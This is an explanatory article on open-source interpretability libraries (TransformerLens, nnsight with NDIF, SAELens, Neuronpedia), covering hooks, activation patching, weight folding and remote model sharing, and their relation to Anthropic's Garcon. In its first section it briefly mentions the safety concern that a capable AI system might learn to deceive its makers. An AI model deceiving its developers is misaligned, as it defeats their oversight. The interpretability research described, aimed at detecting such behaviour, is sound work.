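# TransformerLens, nnsight, SAELens and Neuronpedia: open-source interpretability tools and their use inside frontier AI labs

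## What is an interpretability library, and why did researchers outside the labs build their own?

An interpretability library is software that lets a researcher look inside a neural network while it runs and change what happens there. TransformerLens, nnsight and SAELens are libraries of this kind for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. Neuronpedia is a website where people browse the findings of such research. All four are open source, so anyone can read, copy and change the code, and all four were developed outside the frontier labs, the companies (including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) that train the most capable models. The labs also do interpretability research, but mostly with software the public never sees, so it is hard to establish how much they use the outside tools. The evidence is published code, statements by the labs and the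 tools' maintainers, and inference, and it matters which of these a claim rests on.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the method a trained model uses to do its task. Training produces the model's parameters, a large set of numbers that together do the task well, but nobody wrote down how they do it. In a 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP, Neel Nanda, who wrote TransformerLens, compared the work to recovering a program's source code from the compiled file that a computer executes. He was motivated partly by safety, because he expected that it would be hard to tell from outside whether a very capable system was pursuing the aims its makers intended or had learned to deceive them.

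### What happens when a language model runs

Tutorials still use GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. To process the text "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the software first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. The eight words become ten tokens because "Eiffel" becomes three. The model then looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.

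The ten vectors then pass through twelve layers. In each layer, an attention step lets every position use information from the positions before it, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Each step adds its result to the vector at that position. The running total at each position, from the first layer to the last, is called the residual stream. Any vector the model computes in the residual stream or inside a layer is called an activation.

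After the last layer, the model converts each of the ten vectors into 50,257 scores, one for each possible next token. An early guide to nnsight prints the highest-scoring tokens, which include " a" after "is", " the" after "in", " middle" after "the", " centre" after "city" and " Paris" after the final "of". Someone who asks the model to continue the text sees only "Paris".

By then GPT-2 has computed 92,160 numbers in the residual stream at the ends of its layers alone (ten positions, twelve layers, 768 numbers each), and many more inside the layers. Ordinary inference software, which runs a finished model to answer users, discards nearly all of these numbers as it goes, because storing them would take memory and time and users only need the text. Interpretability researchers need the numbers because they are what they study. On AXRP, Nanda gave the example of the word "nappies", which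 reaches a model as two tokens but which the model evidently recognises as one word. Researchers would look for that recognition in the activations.

### Hooks, caches and interventions

A hook is a function that a researcher attaches to some point in the model. When the run reaches that point, the software passes the activation to the function. The run continues unchanged unless the function returns a different vector, in which case the rest of the model computes with the new one. PyTorch, the framework in which most researchers write neural networks, has hooks built in, so researchers can do this without a library. A good library supplies consistent names for the points, code that works on many models, and far less bookkeeping. TransformerLens has a single command that runs a model and returns its output together with its activations. In nnsight, the user writes ordinary Python that treats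 an internal value as if it were already available, instead of writing hooks.

Caching means keeping a copy of activations for later study. For example, a researcher might cache one layer's activations for a hundred true sentences and a hundred false ones, then check whether the activations differ consistently between the two groups.

Researchers can tell from a cache that some information is present at a layer, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, they use interventions, which are deliberate changes to an activation during a run.

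- **Deletion**, usually called ablation, replaces an activation with zeros or with its average value. Setting the output of GPT-2's first layer to zero, as in nnsight's introductory example, lets the user see what becomes of the prediction without it.
- **Activation patching** copies an activation from one run into another. The early nnsight guide has a run in which the token vectors for "Madison square garden is located in the city of New" overwrite those of a prompt made of ten underscores, and GPT-2 continues the underscores with "York City."
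- **Steering** adds a vector to an activation in order to push the output in some direction. Adding a vector that stands for French, say, might make a model answer an English question in French.

The Madison Square Garden example only demonstrates the mechanism. It replaces all ten token vectors, so nothing of the underscores remains and the second run could hardly end differently from the first. In a real experiment, the researcher copies one activation, from one layer and one position, and repeats the run for many such places. If the answer changes, the copied activation carried something that the answer depends on. The same guide also has a minimal example of steering, which adds a vector of random noise and slightly shifts the last layer's numbers. Real steering uses the same operation, but the hard part is finding a vector that means something.

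### Why outsiders study open-weight models

A hook works inside the model's computation, so using one requires running the model, which in turn requires its parameters. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model such as Gemma, Llama or Qwen, but only the lab has those of a production model, the kind it deploys itself, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. Customers send text to the lab's servers and get text back, so they have nowhere to attach a hook. Even basic facts about a production model may be unpublished. When asked in 2023 how many parameters the model behind ChatGPT had, Nanda answered that OpenAI had not made the number public.

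Renting access to someone else's computers does not change this unless the owner agrees to run the hooks. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which runs nnsight experiments remotely, does run them, but the models it hosts are open-weight.

Lab staff don't have this restriction. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun those experiments on that model. Lab staff sometimes work on open-weight models too. If a lab researcher publishes a paper that used TransformerLens on Gemma, we can conclude that the researcher found it convenient for Gemma, but not that the lab runs it on its own production models.

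Whether findings from small open models hold for large closed ones is a separate empirical question. Nanda's best example in 2023 was the induction head, a component that helps a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. He and his colleagues at Anthropic first found it in two-layer models, and then in every transformer they examined. (All the models discussed here are transformers.) The largest they examined had about 13 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Nanda told AXRP that there was not much data on the question and that he was confused about it.

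### Garcon, and what Nanda took from it

Anthropic had a tool for all this before the open-source libraries existed. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, December 2021) describes the software the company's researchers used to examine its models. Anthropic published the note alongside its first long paper on reverse-engineering transformers, to explain the infrastructure behind that work.

Garcon let researchers study large models from a notebook (a document that mixes code with its results). With a small model, a researcher can load the model in the notebook and attach PyTorch hooks. A large model does not fit on one graphics processor, or even on one machine, and Elhage and colleagues saw no obvious way to study one like this. Garcon therefore ran the model on a server. The researcher supplied a name and the location of the stored model, and the software worked out the configuration and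 the number of processors. The researcher then connected to the server from a notebook, chose from a list of named "probe points" inside the model, and wrote a short function for each chosen point. Garcon sent these functions to the server, where one process per graphics processor carried out the request in step with the others, and gathered the results from the machines that held them. The worked examples in the note are the two most basic operations, reading out an activation and setting a single neuron to zero.

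Garcon sent functions to the model instead of fetching activations from it, because capturing every intermediate value of a large model would produce an enormous volume of numbers, most of them useless for the experiment at hand. A function on the server can reduce a large activation to one summary number before sending anything, or keep a running record. Anthropic's researchers used a function that kept only the current top ten examples to find which pieces of text activate each neuron most, a search that may mean running millions of examples. Transferring all the activations would have made the job slower by orders of magnitude. Neuronpedia now shows similar lists for learned features instead of neurons.

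By their own account, Elhage and colleagues used Garcon in 2021 for essentially all their interpretability work, and other teams at Anthropic had started using it for casual exploration. They preferred it even for models small enough to load in a notebook, because using a server that was already running shortened the wait for a first plot. Their account is not evidence of what Anthropic uses today.

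Anthropic published a description of Garcon but apparently never released the code. The note contains a few illustrative fragments and no link to a repository. On the index page of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the site that carries the company's interpretability papers, the entry for PySvelte, a tool for interactive diagrams, is labeled "github link", while Garcon's is labeled only "note". The reason Elhage and colleagues gave was that their program, though only about 1,000 lines long, relied heavily on Anthropic's existing systems and was "very tied" to the company's model code. They invited people at other labs who wanted something similar to write to them. The code would probably have been of little use to anyone without the rest of Anthropic's software.

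Nanda, the second name on the Garcon note, left Anthropic to do independent research and by early 2023 was about to join DeepMind. In between, he wrote TransformerLens, first called EasyTransformer. He explains in its README (the introductory page that comes with the code) that after leaving he "got extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". Excellent free software existed for using models, such as HuggingFace's, and for training them, such as DeepSpeed, but there was very little for studying their internal workings. He also wanted people outside well-equipped companies to be able to enter the field, and he argued that many of its important open problems need only a small model and a notebook.

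In the same README, Nanda writes that the core features were "heavily inspired by the interface" of Garcon, and he thanks Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah for building it. In both tools, the user attaches functions that read or replace activations as the model runs. This similarity alone would be weak evidence of Garcon's influence, because both tools follow PyTorch's hooks. Nanda's acknowledgement is much stronger evidence, because he had worked at Anthropic and put his name to the description of Garcon.

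The first transfer between the labs and the open-source tools was therefore outwards. TransformerLens took the design of Garcon's interface but not its server. Garcon existed because notebooks fail on large models, and TransformerLens brought the hooks back to the notebook for models small enough to run there. Both tools were meant to give researchers results quickly. Elhage and colleagues cared about the time to a first plot, and Nanda wrote in the README of an early release of TransformerLens that he wanted the gap between an idea and its result to be as small as possible, so that research would "feel like play".

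*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) describes two systems that address the remaining problem of size. nnsight lets a researcher write an experiment to run later on a remote machine, and NDIF runs it on models and processors that many users share. This arrangement is close to Garcon's, though two groups facing the same obstacle could easily have arrived at it separately.

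### The four tools at a glance

Nanda's suggested citation dates TransformerLens to 2022, but the first version on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, was 0.2.0, according to the changelog kept by Safety CLI, a software-security company. A build log at piwheels (2023), which prepares Python packages for small computers, lists version 0.0.1 of nnsight on 20 October 2023. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, dates the nnsight repository to the same day and lists it earlier under Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman's personal account. *SAELens* (Bloom and Chanin, 2024) is software for sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Each learned unit is called a feature, and Neuronpedia gives each feature its own page.

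| Tool | What it does | First release | Founders | Home institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Loads open-weight language models; caches and edits their activations | 2022, as EasyTransformer | Neel Nanda | None; began as an independent project |
| nnsight, with NDIF | Reads and edits the internals of any PyTorch model, locally or on NDIF's servers | October 2023 | Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and the NDIF team | Northeastern University |
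| SAELens | Trains sparse autoencoders and loads ready-made ones | 2024 | Joseph Bloom, with David Chanin | Decode Research, a nonprofit |
| Neuronpedia | Hosts a searchable page for each feature | 2023 | Johnny Lin | Decode Research |

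## How does TransformerLens work?

Until version 3 in April 2026, TransformerLens rebuilt every model it supported. Developers of open-weight models mostly publish them on Hugging Face, a website and a set of software libraries, where each model family has its own code. The families do much the same computation but lay it out differently. For example, GPT-2's code uses one large matrix where Llama's uses three smaller ones. Nanda therefore wrote a single transformer, `HookedTransformer`, and copied each model's parameters into it.

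The difference between `HookedTransformer` and GPT-2's original code matters most inside the attention step. This step consists of several heads that work in parallel, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones to get weights that add up to one, called the attention pattern. It then uses these weights to average the values. `HookedTransformer` stores each head's vectors separately instead of packing all twelve heads together as the original code does, so a researcher can pick out one head by its number.

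### Hook points and the two main commands

Nanda put a hook point around every activation in this common structure, an idea he took from Garcon's probe points, and gave each one a name. For example, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` is the residual stream as it enters the first layer (the library counts from zero), and `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` is that layer's attention pattern. PyTorch's own hooks instead attach to the input or output of a whole block of code, so a researcher who uses them has to know how each model's code is divided up and cannot easily reach a value in the middle of a block.

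The first of the two main commands, `run_with_cache`, runs the model on a text and returns the output scores and the activations, which are stored by hook name. In the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, Nanda runs a 33-token sentence through GPT-2 small and looks up the first layer's attention pattern, which is twelve 33-by-33 grids of numbers, one per head. To save memory with larger models or longer texts, researchers can save only the activations they need and stop the run after the last relevant layer.

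The other command, `run_with_hooks`, takes a text and a list of pairs, each with a hook name and the function to attach there. Nanda's first example sets the values of head 8 in the first layer to zero, which raises the average loss on the sentence from 3.999 to 5.453. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so the typical probability fell from about 1.8% to about 0.4%. That is a large effect for one head out of 144, though we can't tell from it what the head does.

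`run_with_hooks` removes its hooks when the run ends. But if an error in the function stops the run halfway, the hooks can stay on the model and alter later runs without warning. Nanda tells users who see strange results to try `reset_hooks`, which clears the hooks.

A hook function can also read activations without changing them. Nanda uses one to find induction heads in GPT-2 small, giving the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. At each token in the second half, an induction head should attend to the token that followed the same token's first appearance, which is 49 places back. The hook averages each head's attention at that distance, and head 5 in layer 5 scores extremely high. Nanda then runs the same code on DistilGPT-2, a model with half as many layers, and the main thing he has to change is the model's name, because TransformerLens gives every model the same structure.

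### Why the library changes the weights

By default, `HookedTransformer` also altered the parameters as it loaded them, to simplify an operation called LayerNorm. GPT-2 applies LayerNorm to the residual stream before every attention step, before every MLP and once more before it computes the final scores. For a residual stream vector x of 768 numbers, LayerNorm computes

x̂ = (x − mean(x)) / sd(x)

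LayerNorm(x) = w · x̂ + b_LN

where sd is the standard deviation of the 768 numbers, w and b_LN are a scale and a shift that the model learned in training, and the dot multiplies the vectors number by number. A matrix W with a bias b then reads the result. Scaling and shifting are simple enough to merge into that matrix, as the derivation in TransformerLens' *further comments* explains:

W(w · x̂ + b_LN) + b = (W diag(w)) x̂ + (W b_LN + b)

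In a step researchers call folding, the library replaces W with W diag(w) and b with W b_LN + b, where diag(w) is the matrix with w along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. LayerNorm then only subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

A residual stream of two numbers is enough to check the formula. Let x be (3, 1). The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so x̂ is (1, −1). Let w be (2, 0.5), b_LN be (0.1, 0.3), W be the single row (3, 4) and b be zero. In the original model, the input to the matrix is (2.1, −0.2) and the output is 3 × 2.1 + 4 × (−0.2) = 5.5. In the folded model, the input is (1, −1), the weights are (6, 2) and the bias is 1.5, so the output is 6 − 2 + 1.5 = 5.5. The outputs match, but a user who reads the activation just before the matrix will get different values from the two models.

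The library also centres weights. Every part of GPT-2 that reads the residual stream subtracts the mean first, so adding the same constant to all 768 numbers never affects anything later. From each matrix and bias that writes to the residual stream, the library therefore removes the part that only moves this mean:

W_write → W_write − (the mean of each column of W_write)

After that, the residual stream always has a mean of zero. This step relies on LayerNorm subtracting the mean. Llama and Gemma use a variant, RMSNorm, that does not, so the step is not justified for them.

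The last matrix, the unembedding, turns the residual stream into one score (a logit) per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Adding a constant c to every score makes no difference to the probabilities:

softmax(z + c) = softmax(z)

The library uses this freedom to shift the scores at each position so that they average zero. It can also move the bias in each head's values. Because the weights a_j in an attention pattern add up to one,

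Σ a_j (v_j + b_V) = Σ a_j v_j + b_V

and the head passes on b_V unchanged wherever it attends. The library adds this constant to the bias of the whole attention step, where nobody will mistake it for something the head worked out.

These changes make it easier to work out what each part of the model contributed to its output. The residual stream at the end is a sum of everything that the heads and MLPs wrote to it. Once the scale and shift are inside the matrix, the only step between that sum and the scores that does not split neatly into parts is the division by the standard deviation, which has its own hook point. If a researcher treats the standard deviation as fixed, she can calculate how much each head added to the score of one word over another. This is called direct logit attribution, and it is a standard technique in the field. Centring the scores helps a little because it removes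 anything a head adds equally to every word's score, which has no effect on the prediction. The value of centring the residual stream is less clear. The developer who wrote the TransformerLens derivation wrote "I have no idea!" about why removing that direction is useful.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 without a bias on its final scores, but one appears when the library folds the shift of the last LayerNorm into the unembedding. This bias roughly tracks how often each token occurs in text. In the TransformerLens notebook, the comma gets 7.03 and " the" gets 6.98, while the lowest tokens, mostly control characters and fragments of rare text, get about −3.84. " John" gets 2.90 and " Mary" gets 1.60, so, all else equal, GPT-2 gives " John" 3.66 times the probability of " Mary".

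The altered model gives the same probabilities as the original, apart from rounding, but its internal values are different, which can lead to mistakes. The tutorial for Tuned Lens, a tool that shows how a model's prediction develops from layer to layer, loads GPT-2 with folding switched off. Tuned Lens applies the final LayerNorm itself, so on a folded model the scale and shift would be applied twice.

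### Activation patching, with numbers

Nanda's worked example of activation patching uses two prompts that differ by one word. Both begin "After John and Mary went to the store" and stop just before the name of the person who receives a bottle of milk. Mary gives the bottle in the clean prompt, and John gives it in the corrupted prompt.

The correct next word is "John" for the clean prompt and "Mary" for the corrupted one. He measures the answer by the logit difference, which is the score for "John" minus the score for "Mary" at the last position. It should be positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one.

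The researcher runs the clean prompt with `run_with_cache` and keeps the activations. She runs the corrupted prompt and notes its logit difference. Then she runs the corrupted prompt again with `run_with_hooks`, using a function that overwrites one activation, at one layer and one position, with its value from the clean run. The formula for the result is

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

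Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt, −1.0 on the corrupted prompt and 2.0 after the patch. The score is (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75, so patching this one activation restored three quarters of the gap between the clean and corrupted prompts. A score of 0 means the patch didn't change the logit difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. Scores can fall somewhat outside this range. GPT-2's built-in preference for "John" doesn't distort the score, because it adds the same amount to all three measurements and the subtractions cancel it.

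The real logit differences for GPT-2 small are 4.276 and −2.738, a gap of 7.014, so a patch that scored 0.75 would have a logit difference of about 2.52. Nanda patches the residual stream at the start of each of the twelve layers and at each of the 17 positions (16 tokens of text and a start marker), which makes 204 runs. In the early layers, patching affects the logit difference only at the position of the giver's name, because the prompts are identical everywhere else. Heads in layers 7 and 8 then move the information to the last position, where the model uses it to choose the name, so a researcher studying how GPT-2 does this task can look closely at those two layers.

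Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, went much further with the same task, using the library (then called EasyTransformer) to map a whole circuit of heads. The TransformerLens gallery lists other research that used the library. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that a small transformer had learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, using trigonometric identities. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated part of the search for circuits with an algorithm that removes connections the model doesn't need. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (Nanda, 2023) reported that a model trained only on lists of Othello moves kept track of the board, and recorded each square as "mine"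 or "yours" rather than black or white.

### What re-implementation cost

The models in those papers are all small enough to run in a notebook, and the design suited small, familiar models best. Larson (2026), the maintainer who finished version 3, wrote in his announcement, *TransformerLens 3.0*, that adding new models had been the hardest part of versions 1 and 2. Contributors had to write code for each new architecture by hand and reproduce every detail of the original, because any mistake could change the model's output. By version 2.0 the library covered roughly two dozen model families, and requests for others kept piling up.

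Users did run into such errors. Ecosyste.ms' *Issues*, which indexes the project's bug reports, lists one from around version 2.0 titled "Mixtral generates nonsense", which drew 42 comments before it was closed. (Mixtral is an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.) Another user reported that Llama 3's output differed from that of the Hugging Face version, and the maintainers marked this as a bug of high complexity. In early 2025, around version 2.13, one report said that Llama 3.3 70B did not work, and in another a user asked whether the library had put Gemma 2's two types of attention layer in the wrong order. Both carry the label "implementation-inaccuracy", so the maintainers had enough of these problems to need a category. We can't tell from titles and labels how large each error was or how many published results it affected.

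Some errors originate outside the library's code. In *[Bug Report] Qwen gives nonsensical output when used on 'mps'*, the user mistovek016 reported that a Qwen model produced gibberish, mostly in Chinese, on a MacBook's graphics chip but normal text on a rented cloud processor. The fault could lie in TransformerLens or in PyTorch's support for Apple's chips. In *Batch vs single prompt outputs differ when using ReplacementModel*, louislichen reported that Llama 3.1 8B, used with a program that runs on top of TransformerLens, gave different results when several prompts were run together than when they were run one at a time. This kind of error is worse for research than gibberish because the output still looks normal.

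Some mismatches arise even where the algebra is correct. Computers store model parameters with limited precision, so a folded matrix rounds a little differently from the original. This is usually harmless, but it can matter in Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only the few sub-networks that score highest for it. A tiny rounding error can change which sub-networks are chosen. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that in tests of Mixtral at half precision, the errors in the final output scores had a standard deviation of about 0.002. The project advises users to skip the weight processing or to store the numbers more precisely.

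TransformerLens was also limited in the size of model it could run. The parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than most single graphics processors can hold. When Nanda wrote the TransformerLens notebook, the library could not split a model across several processors, which he thought necessary above about 7 billion parameters. The developers added this later, but users still reported failures with it, including one with Llama 3 70B. The library also had to use slower attention code because it offers a hook on the full attention pattern, which the fastest attention software never writes out.

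### Version 3 wraps the original model

In version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, `TransformerBridge` instead loads a model with its original Hugging Face code and puts hook points around its parts. Contributors write one adapter for each architecture, which then works for every model with that architecture. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* requires each adapter to supply the model's settings, a map from Hugging Face's component names to the library's, and rules for reshaping the weights. Larson was also working on a tool that would use Claude to write the first draft of an adapter.

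The migration guide from TransformerLens shows how little of a typical notebook has to change. The import and the loading command are different:

- Before: `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")`
- After: `TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")`

`run_with_cache` and `run_with_hooks` work as before. The hook names now follow a more regular pattern, so `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` has become `blocks.0.hook_in`, but the old names still work.

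The change most likely to cause problems for existing users is that the bridge keeps Hugging Face's raw weights, without folding or centring them, unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which applies the old processing. If someone moves an old notebook to version 3 without adding this call, the model's predictions will stay the same but its activations will differ. An analysis that assumes folded weights, such as direct logit attribution, could then give wrong numbers without an error message. Raw weights do make it easier to compare results with other tools that run the same Hugging Face model.

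Larson announced support for 48 architectures and 9,000 models. By June 2026, the TransformerLens README listed more than 50 architecture families and more than 9,000 models. At launch, each adapter covered an average of nearly 190 models, because Hugging Face hosts many variants of popular models. A later update added 154 models with a single adapter for one family of translation models.

A model can also be listed as supported before it has been tested. The command that lists supported models, documented in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.sources.transformers module*, includes unverified models unless the user chooses to see only verified ones. The table in TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models* has separate columns for each model's status, text quality and verification date. The project was still verifying the listed models, and it tests text quality only in English.

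According to TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence*, the test program that verifies a model first compares its output with Hugging Face's. It then checks that the hooks fire, that folding and centring work, and that the model writes sensible text. At ordinary 32-bit precision, the two outputs typically differ by less than 0.00005, and the developers treat a gap of 0.0001 or more as suspicious. To tell a bug from rounding error, they repeat the run at 64 bits, which shrinks rounding error by about eight orders of magnitude but leaves a gap caused by a bug unchanged. The program does not cover Mamba, a family of models that work without attention, for which the developers wrote 81 separate tests.

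The bridge wraps the original code, but its results can still differ because it does part of the computation itself. For example, it builds the attention pattern from the attention scores so that users have something to hook. This is less re-implementation than before, but it still leaves room for mistakes. The same debugging guide has a long list of ways in which a new adapter can go wrong, such as forgetting that Gemma scales its token vectors or using the wrong constant for encoding positions. Hugging Face also does not expose many of the values inside a layer, so matching outputs cannot prove that every hook name leads to the right activation.

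At the release, the bridge lacked the old option for spreading a large model over several processors, and Larson listed this among the work for the following three months. Users who needed the option could stay with `HookedTransformer`, which works throughout version 3, but the developers intend to remove it in the next major version. They had also suspended the acceptance tests for `HookedTransformer` because of a fault in their testing system, so changes to the old code went in almost untested at that level, as TransformerLens' *Contributing* warns.

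The developers originally planned for the bridge to support models outside Hugging Face. In a funding request on Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects, they wrote that one configuration file would be enough to connect any architecture, and that this would allow research "in closed environments where HuggingFace hosted models may not be the target". Frontier labs are one example of such an environment, but the request is not evidence that any lab had asked for the feature or has used it.

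## How do nnsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric work?

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each. A server with eight 80-gigabyte graphics processors has 640 gigabytes of memory, which is too little for the parameters alone, and running the model also takes memory for activations. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits would halve their size, but a researcher would then be studying a slightly different model. To study the original model, she needs at least two such servers and software that splits the model between them.

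Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues judged that research groups with high-end processors could work with models of up to about 70 billion parameters. For larger models, researchers have to fit their experiment into the code that splits the model across many processors, which is difficult and unrelated to their research question. NDIF handles that work, so they write only the experiment.

### One experiment, line by line

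In a short example from the paper, the researcher changes three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and the model completes "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth". The essential code, slightly condensed, is five lines long.

- `lm = LanguageModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B")` builds an outline of the model. At this point nnsight downloads only the description of the model's structure and creates empty placeholders of the right shapes, so the line works on a laptop even for a model of 405 billion parameters.
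- `mlp = lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj` selects the last matrix of the MLP in the seventeenth layer. The inputs to this matrix are the activations of the MLP's neurons.
- `with lm.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):` opens what the paper calls a tracing context. The indented lines below it are the experiment.
- `mlp.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10` sets three neurons to 10. The colon means every prompt in the batch, and −1 means the last token.
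- `out = lm.output.save()` keeps the model's output scores. Without `.save()`, nnsight would throw them away when the run ended, as it does with every value the user has not asked to keep.

After the block, ordinary Python picks the token with the highest score and prints it.

The fourth line overwrites numbers that do not exist until the model runs. nnsight therefore uses deferred execution, taking in the whole block first and carrying it out during the run. Because it has the complete block beforehand, nnsight can carry it out anywhere. Setting `remote=True` sends the block to NDIF; otherwise, it runs on the researcher's own machine. Researchers can therefore debug an experiment on a small local model and then run nearly the same code on a large remote one.

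Activation patching takes barely more code. In another example from the paper, the researcher runs "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of" in one batch. One line copies the sixth layer's activation at the last token of "Colosseum" over the activation at the last token of "Louvre", and the model's answer for the Louvre changes from Paris to Rome.

### The intervention graph, and what replaced it

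In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described, nnsight turned the code in the block into a data structure called the intervention graph. Reading `.input` or `.output` inside the block returned a stand-in for a value the model had not yet computed. Any operation on a stand-in, such as adding to it or overwriting part of it, produced another stand-in and added a step to the graph.

The formal definition starts from the model, which is itself a graph C = (V, A, E). V is the set of values, A is the set of operations, and E is the set of arrows that show which values go into and come out of which operations. An intervention is a second, smaller graph C′ = (V′, A′, E′), with two sets of arrows that connect it to the model:

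getters: G ⊆ V × A′

setters: S ⊆ V′ × A

A getter carries a value from the model into an operation of the experiment, and a setter carries a value from the experiment back into an operation of the model. In the example above, a getter passes the 17th layer's neuron activations to an operation that sets three of them to 10, and a setter passes the result to the model's next matrix multiplication. Another getter passes the output scores to the operation that saves them.

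The combined graph must not contain a loop. A researcher cannot use an activation from layer 20 to change layer 5 in the same run, because the activation at layer 20 depends on layer 5. She needs a second run for that. nnsight lets her group several runs into a session and send them to the server as one request, so that one run can use values from an earlier run without first sending them back to her computer.

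When the block ended, nnsight attached PyTorch hooks to the parts of the model the experiment mentioned, ran each step as the model reached the relevant part, and then removed the hooks. It could also save the graph as a JSON file. Researchers could store that file, compare versions of it, or send it to another machine, which is how they submitted experiments to NDIF.

Later versions no longer build this graph. According to the nnsight documentation for version 0.6.2, the library copies the source code inside the block, skips the block, and runs the copied code in a separate thread (a second line of execution within the same program) alongside the model. When the code requests a layer's output, its thread waits until the model reaches that layer. A hook then passes the real activation to the code, which reads or changes it, and the model continues with the result. The introduction to version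 0.8.4 describes the same behaviour from the user's side.

This makes nnsight more like ordinary Python. A researcher can print an activation or use an `if` statement that depends on its value, which is awkward with a stand-in that has no value yet. But she has to access the model's layers in the order they run. If her code requests layer 5 and then layer 2, nnsight stops with an error because layer 2 has already run. The graph design was less strict about order because nnsight sorted the steps by the part of the model they depended on. The new design can also cause a problem for people who study text as the model generates it. If they loop over the generated tokens without specifying an end, the loop keeps waiting for another token and the code after it never runs.

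### Different names in different models

nnsight leaves a model's own code in place, as TransformerLens has done only since version 3, and it works even on image generators. But the user has to know how each model is laid out. GPT-2's layers are at `model.transformer.h` and Llama's are at `model.model.layers`.

The format of a layer's output can also change between versions. In the examples for version 0.6.2, a GPT-2 layer returns a group of values with the activation first, so the code uses `.output[0]` to get it. In the examples for 0.8.4, the layer returns the activation itself, and `.output[0]` would select the first prompt in the batch. An old notebook that set a layer's output to zero for several prompts could now change only the first, with no error message.

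nnterp, a package that runs on top of nnsight, supplies standard names. In the code that accompanies NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices*, `model.layers_output[1]` is the output of the second layer, whatever the model's developers called it. This gives nnsight users much of the convenience of TransformerLens' common hook names while the original model code does the computing.

### How NDIF shares one model among many users

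The nnsight library existed before the National Deep Inference Fabric. In a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, the nnsight team argued that very large models would be too inconvenient for most people to run locally, and that nnsight could give them the same freedom with a remote model as with a local one. A follow-up announced that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had just funded a service based on nnsight.

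NDIF keeps models loaded so that researchers can share them, and it accepts experiments that may last only a fraction of a second. On an ordinary computing cluster, a researcher reserves machines, loads her own copy of a model and has exclusive use of the machines until her reservation ends, so the processors sit idle while she reads her results. If ten researchers each loaded Llama 3.1 405B, they would need 8,100 gigabytes of memory for parameters, compared with 810 for one shared copy.

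Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described a design in which a request went to a web server, which passed it to the service running the chosen model. A large model is split into shards, one per processor, and each shard holds a slice of every big matrix. Every shard received the whole experiment. When the experiment accessed an activation spread over several processors, NDIF gathered the pieces, applied the intervention to the complete activation and split it up again. The researcher could therefore write her code as if the model ran on a single processor. The server returned only the values she had marked with `.save()`.

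NDIF kept users apart in several ways:

- An intervention changed activations only during its own run, so the next user found the model as it was before.
- Users could not alter the shared parameters. An experiment that needed to change parameters worked on a copy.
- Users took turns. Two experiments could use the same loaded model one after the other, but not in the same pass.

The developers planned to let several users share a pass by putting their prompts into one batch and restricting each experiment to its own rows. nnsight already separates rows this way when one user runs several prompts together.

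NDIF also leaves it to each model's developer to decide who can use the model. nnsight has to fetch a model's outline from Hugging Face before it can send a request. Some developers, including Meta, require people to apply for access there, and anyone without that access cannot use the model through NDIF either.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues saw sharing a model among users as the main difference from Garcon. They argued that strangers could not safely share a model on a server that runs any function users send, and that each Garcon user therefore needed a separate copy, which is expensive. An intervention graph is safer because it can contain only operations that the server supports.

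That argument applies to the graph, but nnsight now captures and runs the user's own Python code. This brings it closer to Garcon's design, and NDIF must confine the code by some other means. The introductory documentation does not explain how. Confinement matters less inside a company, where all the users are colleagues, than on a public service.

### Hardware, access and models

NDIF runs on Delta, a cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. NDIF's *The Fabric* lists two kinds of processor there, Nvidia's H200 and the smaller A40. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight have 1,128 gigabytes, enough to hold the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B. The paper instead named DeltaAI, a sister system at the same centre, as the primary hardware, so NDIF has either moved or uses both.

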